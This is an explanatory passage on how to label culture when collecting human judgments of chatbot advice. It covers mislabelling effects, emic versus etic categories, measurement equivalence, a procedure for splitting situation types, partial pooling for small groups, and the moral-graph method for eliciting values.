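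Like errors in language labels, wrong culture labels usually make real differences look smaller. Suppose approval is 70% in culture A and 30% in culture B. If 20% of the people labelled A belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B belong to A, the measured rates are 62% and 38%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 24. In general, if fractions e and f of the two labelled groups are mislabelled, the gap is multiplied by 1 − e − f. This assumes that the mislabelled people are typical of their own culture. People who choose to prompt in English may be younger or have spent more time abroad, in which case the measured gap could be too large or too small.

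### Choosing a better label

The person who writes a prompt and the people who judge it need separate labels. The judges' background matters most for comparing norms. If Koreans and Mexicans judge the same prompt, their answers are comparable whoever wrote it. The prompt needs only the cultural facts that affect the situation, such as where it takes place and what the people involved expect of each other.

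**Stated country** is the simplest label and the easiest to connect to survey data. The analyst should record what the country refers to. A Persian speaker in Sydney who asks how to refuse a cousin in Tehran has mentioned two countries, and the cousin's expectations may matter more than the user's address. A country inferred from an internet connection is less reliable, since it only shows where the user or their VPN server is. Country also hides regional and ethnic differences, which is why Gelfand kept separate samples for Hong Kong and for the two parts of Germany.

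**Self-description** fits individual users better. Someone who writes "we're a Korean family in Los Angeles and my parents still expect this" has named the relevant culture and explained why it matters. Few users are likely to do this, and those who do probably have problems that already involve culture, so they don't represent other users. The descriptions are also hard to group, since "Asian", "Korean" and "second generation" overlap. Little published research seems to label chatbot users this way. Asking every user about their background would fill the gaps but would mean collecting sensitive information that most answers don't require.

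**Survey panels** give the analyst the most control, because the organiser can ask judges where they grew up, how long they have lived there and which languages they use at home. The organiser can also show all judges the same prompts in the same proportions, which prevents the false difference in the first example. Panels are slower and more expensive, and their members may not resemble chatbot users. Because panel members judge other people's problems, they may also be more willing to recommend a blunt refusal than someone who has to face the relative afterwards.

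A panel is the best of the three for comparing norms. Stated country and self-description are more useful for deciding which of the panel's findings apply to a new prompt. When a prompt provides neither, the analyst should leave the label blank and store the language in a separate field.

A panel can also test how much language matters on its own. The organiser recruits people from one country who read both Korean and English, and assigns each person at random to one version of the prompt. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the language or the translation, since the two groups have the same background. To vary the country while holding the language fixed, the organiser can give the same Spanish text to people in Mexico, Spain and Venezuela. Local readers should check the text first, because a word that is neutral in Madrid may be rude in Caracas.

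## Deciding when one situation type should become several

In the earlier loan example, 70% of people in culture A and 30% in culture B approved of a blunt refusal to an older relative. Norm-setters can keep one situation type and store a norm for each group, or create two types on the grounds that an elder's request is a favour in some families and an obligation for the user in others.

The main argument for a shared type is that it keeps the disagreement visible. Anyone who reads the entry sees both figures and can ask what explains them. After a split, each type shows a clear majority and nothing in the list connects the two. Norm-setters could hide any disagreement this way by declaring that people who disagree are in different situations. A shared type also suits families whose members hold different norms. A user in Los Angeles who wants to refuse an uncle in Busan needs to know how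 each side may see the refusal.

The argument for separate types is that roles and obligations partly define a situation, so a shared type imposes one culture's description on everyone. A user whose uncle paid her school fees might describe refusing him a loan as failing to repay a debt, which the seemingly neutral label "declining a relative's request for a loan" leaves out. Mostowlansky and Rota's *Emic and etic* (2020) recounts a similar example from the linguist Kenneth Pike. Family members can say they are having breakfast, and not merely eating together in the morning, only because their culture supplies the category.

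*Language Unalignability* (2026) offers some support for separate types. It argues that certain concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language, because the two languages use them differently in conversation, attach different older meanings to them or draw their boundaries differently. However, it defines a failed match relative to a particular encoder, so a concept that fails with one encoder can still match with another, and bilingual readers might match it easily.

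The argument for separate types is a good reason to include obligations when describing a situation. But families within one culture also differ in what their members owe each other, so the argument doesn't show that types should be divided by culture.

### Emic and etic categories

Pike coined the terms "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics classifies the sounds of all languages under one scheme, while phonemics studies which differences in sound matter to the speakers of one language. English speakers treat r and l as different sounds, so "rip" and "lip" are different words, but they treat a Scottish r and a London r as the same sound. Similarly, an etic category belongs to a scheme that a researcher devises in advance to compare cultures, while an emic category is a distinction that members of one culture treat as significant, consciously or not.

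"Refusing a loan to a relative of an older generation" is an etic category. The distinction between a father's older brother and a mother's brother could be emic for Korean families where it affects how a person may refuse.

Pike thought that etic categories had no special status and were just the emic categories of scholars. The anthropologist Marvin Harris disagreed, and judged etic categories by whether they helped scientists find general patterns, even if the people being studied rejected them. Farmers in southern India told him that they fed male and female calves alike, but the males were significantly more likely to die. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling male calves, which they had little use for, by pulling them away from their mothers' teats.

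If Pike is right, a list of situation types that a chatbot company writes in English reflects the company's own categories, so people from other cultures should review it. Harris's calf example is a reason not to rely on reviewers alone, because people may say that they treat all relatives alike but judge particular cases differently depending on the relative.

Cross-cultural psychologists have tried to combine studying one culture intensively with comparing many, though Berry describes a tension between the two in *IMPOSED ETICS—EMICS—DERIVED ETICS*. Researchers can begin with an imposed etic, a category from their own culture, and then study each culture in its own terms. The categories that turn out to fit all the cultures are derived etics. For example, norm-setters might begin with "setting boundaries with relatives" and end with "refusing a request from someone who may have a claim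 on the user's help".

### Measurement equivalence

A label that suits every group doesn't guarantee that the groups' judgments are comparable. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, distinguish three levels of equivalence between scores from different cultures:

- **Construct equivalence** means that the scores measure the same concept in each culture. Without it, there is no basis for comparison.
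- **Metric equivalence** means that the scores have the same unit but may have different zero points, like temperatures in Celsius and Kelvin. Differences are comparable, but levels are not.
- **Scalar equivalence** means that both the unit and the zero point are the same, so researchers can compare the scores directly.

Suppose people rate replies to the relative from 0 to 10. People in A rate a refusal with an excuse 8 and a blunt refusal 5, while people in B rate them 6 and 3. With metric equivalence, norm-setters can say that bluntness lowers the rating by three points in both cultures. They need scalar equivalence to say that people in B approve less of both replies, because people in B might use lower numbers for the same level of approval.

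Construct equivalence is closest to the question of whether to split a type. He and van de Vijver give the example of filial piety, which in most cultures includes respecting, caring for and loving one's parents. In Chinese culture, it also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility to them. They recommend comparing only the parts that all the cultures share, and acknowledging that the comparison leaves out some of the Chinese concept.

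Norm-setters can likewise use a shared situation type for refusing an elder's request and a separate one for a problem with no counterpart elsewhere, such as how Korean siblings should divide the cost of ancestral rites.

Separate types make cultures harder to compare, a drawback He and van de Vijver describe for questionnaires. A researcher can translate an existing questionnaire closely, change the items that don't fit, or write a new one for the culture. A new questionnaire fits best, but its results can't be compared numerically with those from other cultures. Close translation allows that comparison but may miss what matters locally. *MET*, a paper on moral reasoning in several languages, criticizes evaluation datasets in its field for relying on direct translation instead of cultural adaptation.

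### A procedure for splitting a type

When groups disagree about a matched situation, norm-setters can proceed as follows:

1. State the feature that changes the fitting answer. "The user is Korean" is too vague, whereas "the family expects younger members to support older ones" is specific enough to test.
2. Ask whether the feature also varies within each culture.
3. If it does, split the type by the feature and not by the culture.
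4. If it doesn't, or if the groups still disagree after the split, keep one type and record a norm for each group.
5. Have people from each group review the labels.

To find the feature, norm-setters can ask the judges for their reasons. They can use the format from *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), in which participants judged moral dilemmas in several languages. Participants chose between two actions, explained the choice and its consequence, and reported which factors and values influenced them. The influence of factors such as emotions and the law differed between languages. Norm-setters can test a reported factor by changing it in the prompt and asking for new judgments.

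Suppose the loan prompt doesn't mention what the user's family expects, so judges assume the family is like their own. In both cultures, 90% of judges who assume no duty to support elders approve of a blunt refusal, compared with 10% of those who assume a duty. A quarter of the judges in A and three quarters of those in B assume a duty. Overall approval is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70% in A and 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30% in B, the same figures as at the start of this section. Splitting the situation type by whether there is a duty removes the whole difference between the cultures. If users' families resemble the judges', splitting by culture instead would give a quarter of the users in each culture advice meant for the other kind of family.

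The split may not remove the whole gap. If people in A still approve more often when the prompt states that the family expects support, the groups have different norms, and the entry should show a figure for each group.

A split by feature is useful only if the chatbot can find out which type applies. When a user doesn't mention the family's expectations, the chatbot can ask about them or explain how they would change its advice. Guessing from the user's country would bring back the split by culture.

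In the final step, reviewers read each label with a sample of prompts from their own group. They check whether the label fits, favours one side or omits a distinction they would make. "Setting boundaries with family" favours the user, while "neglecting a family duty" favours the relative. "An older relative asks for a loan the user does not want to give" favours neither. Each group needs several reviewers of different ages and backgrounds. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that even reviewers with long experience of a culture can't know all its norms.

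A language model is a poor substitute for these reviewers. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgments varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

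### Applying the procedure to three cases

| Question | Feature that changes the answer | Does it vary within a culture? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I refuse a loan to an older relative? | What the family expects, and who is listening | Yes | Split by these features, with group norms for any remaining gap |
| May I record a phone call with my boss? | Which jurisdiction's law applies | Often | Record the jurisdiction, with no norm per culture |
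| Which honorifics should I use in this email? | The email's language and the writer's relationship to the reader | Yes | Split by relationship and record the email's language |

The part about who is listening comes from an example in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, who took three norms from one Chinese answer about respecting elders. Under these norms, it is impolite to confront elders directly even when they are wrong, acceptable to argue with them in private, and shameful to point out their mistakes in front of a crowd. The setting therefore changes what is appropriate within a single culture. The setting would probably also matter to an American whose uncle asks for money at a family dinner.

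The law on recording a call can differ within one country. New York requires the consent of only one person on the call, while California generally requires everyone's consent for a confidential call. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles is subject to California law, regardless of how people in Seoul view secret recordings. The procedure calls for a split by jurisdiction, but a separate type for each one would repeat the same norm dozens of times. In every jurisdiction, the chatbot should find out where the people on the call are, explain the law there and say when the user needs a lawyer. Recording the jurisdiction in a field of the prompt's record avoids this repetition. A separate type makes sense where the law changes what is at stake, for example where the user could go to prison.

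The right way to address a professor in an email depends on the email's language, which may differ from the prompt's. A student might ask in Korean how to address a professor in English. A pipeline that translates every prompt into English should therefore store the email's language as a fact about the situation. For an email in Korean, the right forms also depend on rank, age and closeness, which vary within Korea. If Australians and Singaporeans still disagree about using a professor's first name when the relationship and the email's language are the same, norm-setters should keep one situation type and record both norms.

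### Partial pooling for small groups

Norms for each group are hard to estimate when some groups have few judges. The average of ten Georgian judges is unreliable, but replacing it with the average of all groups would ignore what the Georgians said. Partial pooling combines the two. The group's own mean gets the weight

w = t / (t + s/n)

and the overall mean gets 1 − w. Here t is the variance between groups, s is the variance within them and n is the number of judges in the group.

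The weight reflects how reliable each mean is as an estimate of the group's true mean. The group's own mean has an error variance of s/n because it depends on who happens to answer. The overall mean has an error variance of about t because groups differ. Weighting each mean by the inverse of its error variance gives the group's own mean a weight of (n/s) / (n/s + 1/t), which simplifies to the formula above.

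For yes-or-no answers scored 1 and 0, s is at most 0.25, reached when a group is evenly divided. If t is 0.04, groups' approval rates typically differ from the overall mean by 20 percentage points. The table uses these two values and assumes that 80% of the group's judges approve, compared with 50% overall.

| Judges in the group | Weight on the group's own mean | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
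| 5 | 0.44 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 78% |

The analyst estimates t by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed group means. If groups of ten have means with a variance of 0.065, the estimate is 0.065 − 0.25/10 = 0.04. This estimate is very rough when there are only two or three groups.

A good split should lower t, because groups disagree less once the prompt states the decisive feature. If t falls from 0.04 to 0.005, a group of ten gets a weight of only 0.17, so its estimate comes mostly from other groups' judgments. If t stays high, either the norms differ or the norm-setters haven't found the right feature.

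The drawback of partial pooling is that it pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards those for the others. If a group's true approval rate is 90% and the overall rate is 50%, samples of ten will give an average estimate of 75%. This understates the differences that separate norms are meant to record. Norm-setters should show the group's raw mean and size beside the pooled figure, and recruit more judges where the two figures are far apart. They should also count each group equally in the overall mean, so that the largest group doesn't pull the others towards its view.

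Pooling makes no sense for legal rules. Averaging the New York and California rules on recording would produce a law that applies nowhere.

### Moral graphs

The choice of situation types also affects methods that ask people for values instead of verdicts. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed collecting values in a moral graph. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, because the person considers this attention part of living well and not just a means to an end. The graph links pairs of values and records which one participants consider wiser in a given context, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes these contexts from users' prompts, so they serve as situation types.

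The researchers build the graph in five steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what to consider when answering a prompt, then summarises the value on a card that the participant can edit.
2. Software merges duplicate cards.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets a link from the old value to the new one for that context.
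5. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, ranks the values in each context. A value gains more from a link if the value it improves on also ranks highly.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial, funded by OpenAI, with 500 Americans recruited through Prolific, a service for finding research participants. The sample was representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three prompts, which the paper gives in English. The prompts came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 links. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

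These results are encouraging for a divided country, but they don't show that the method works across cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well it would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

In an international trial, a shared context could hide a minority's view, because a link needs only an overall majority. Storing each vote with the voter's culture would fix this, as it would for pooled approval rates.

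Separate contexts could also hide the disagreement. If the language model writes different contexts for Korean and English prompts about the same situation, each context gets its own links and its own wisest value, and nobody would notice that the two groups answered the same question differently.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a conflict between two values can be illusory because each applies in a different context. This is convincing when the contexts differ in something like how badly a relative needs money, but much less so when they differ only in the culture of the people asking. The splitting procedure tests for this by allowing a new context only for a feature that also varies within each culture.

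Some conflicts will remain. If groups disagree about which of two values is wiser, the combined graph may contain a cycle that ranks each above the other. The American trial produced only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its links when they combined the results. They suggest that cycles may call for separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

A multilingual trial would also face the language confound. In the American trial, software chose three stories to show each participant, based on how close the stories' values were to the participant's own in embedding space. If the embeddings strongly reflected language, Korean speakers would mostly see stories about values from Korean cards, and the graph would contain few links between languages. Choosing some stories from each language would prevent this.

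The stories could favour one culture, because Klingefjord and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The model might write a more persuasive story about moving from family duty to independence than about the reverse. They acknowledge the risk of model bias. Researchers could measure it by writing a story for each direction and showing each participant one of the two at random.

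No multilingual trial of a moral graph appears to have been published since. The closest studies collected moral judgments in several languages without building a graph. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Wu and Piper gathered the morals people wrote for stories across 14 language-culture pairs, and *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* recorded the values behind people's choices. Neither study asked participants to judge which of two values was wiser in a given context, as a moral graph requires.
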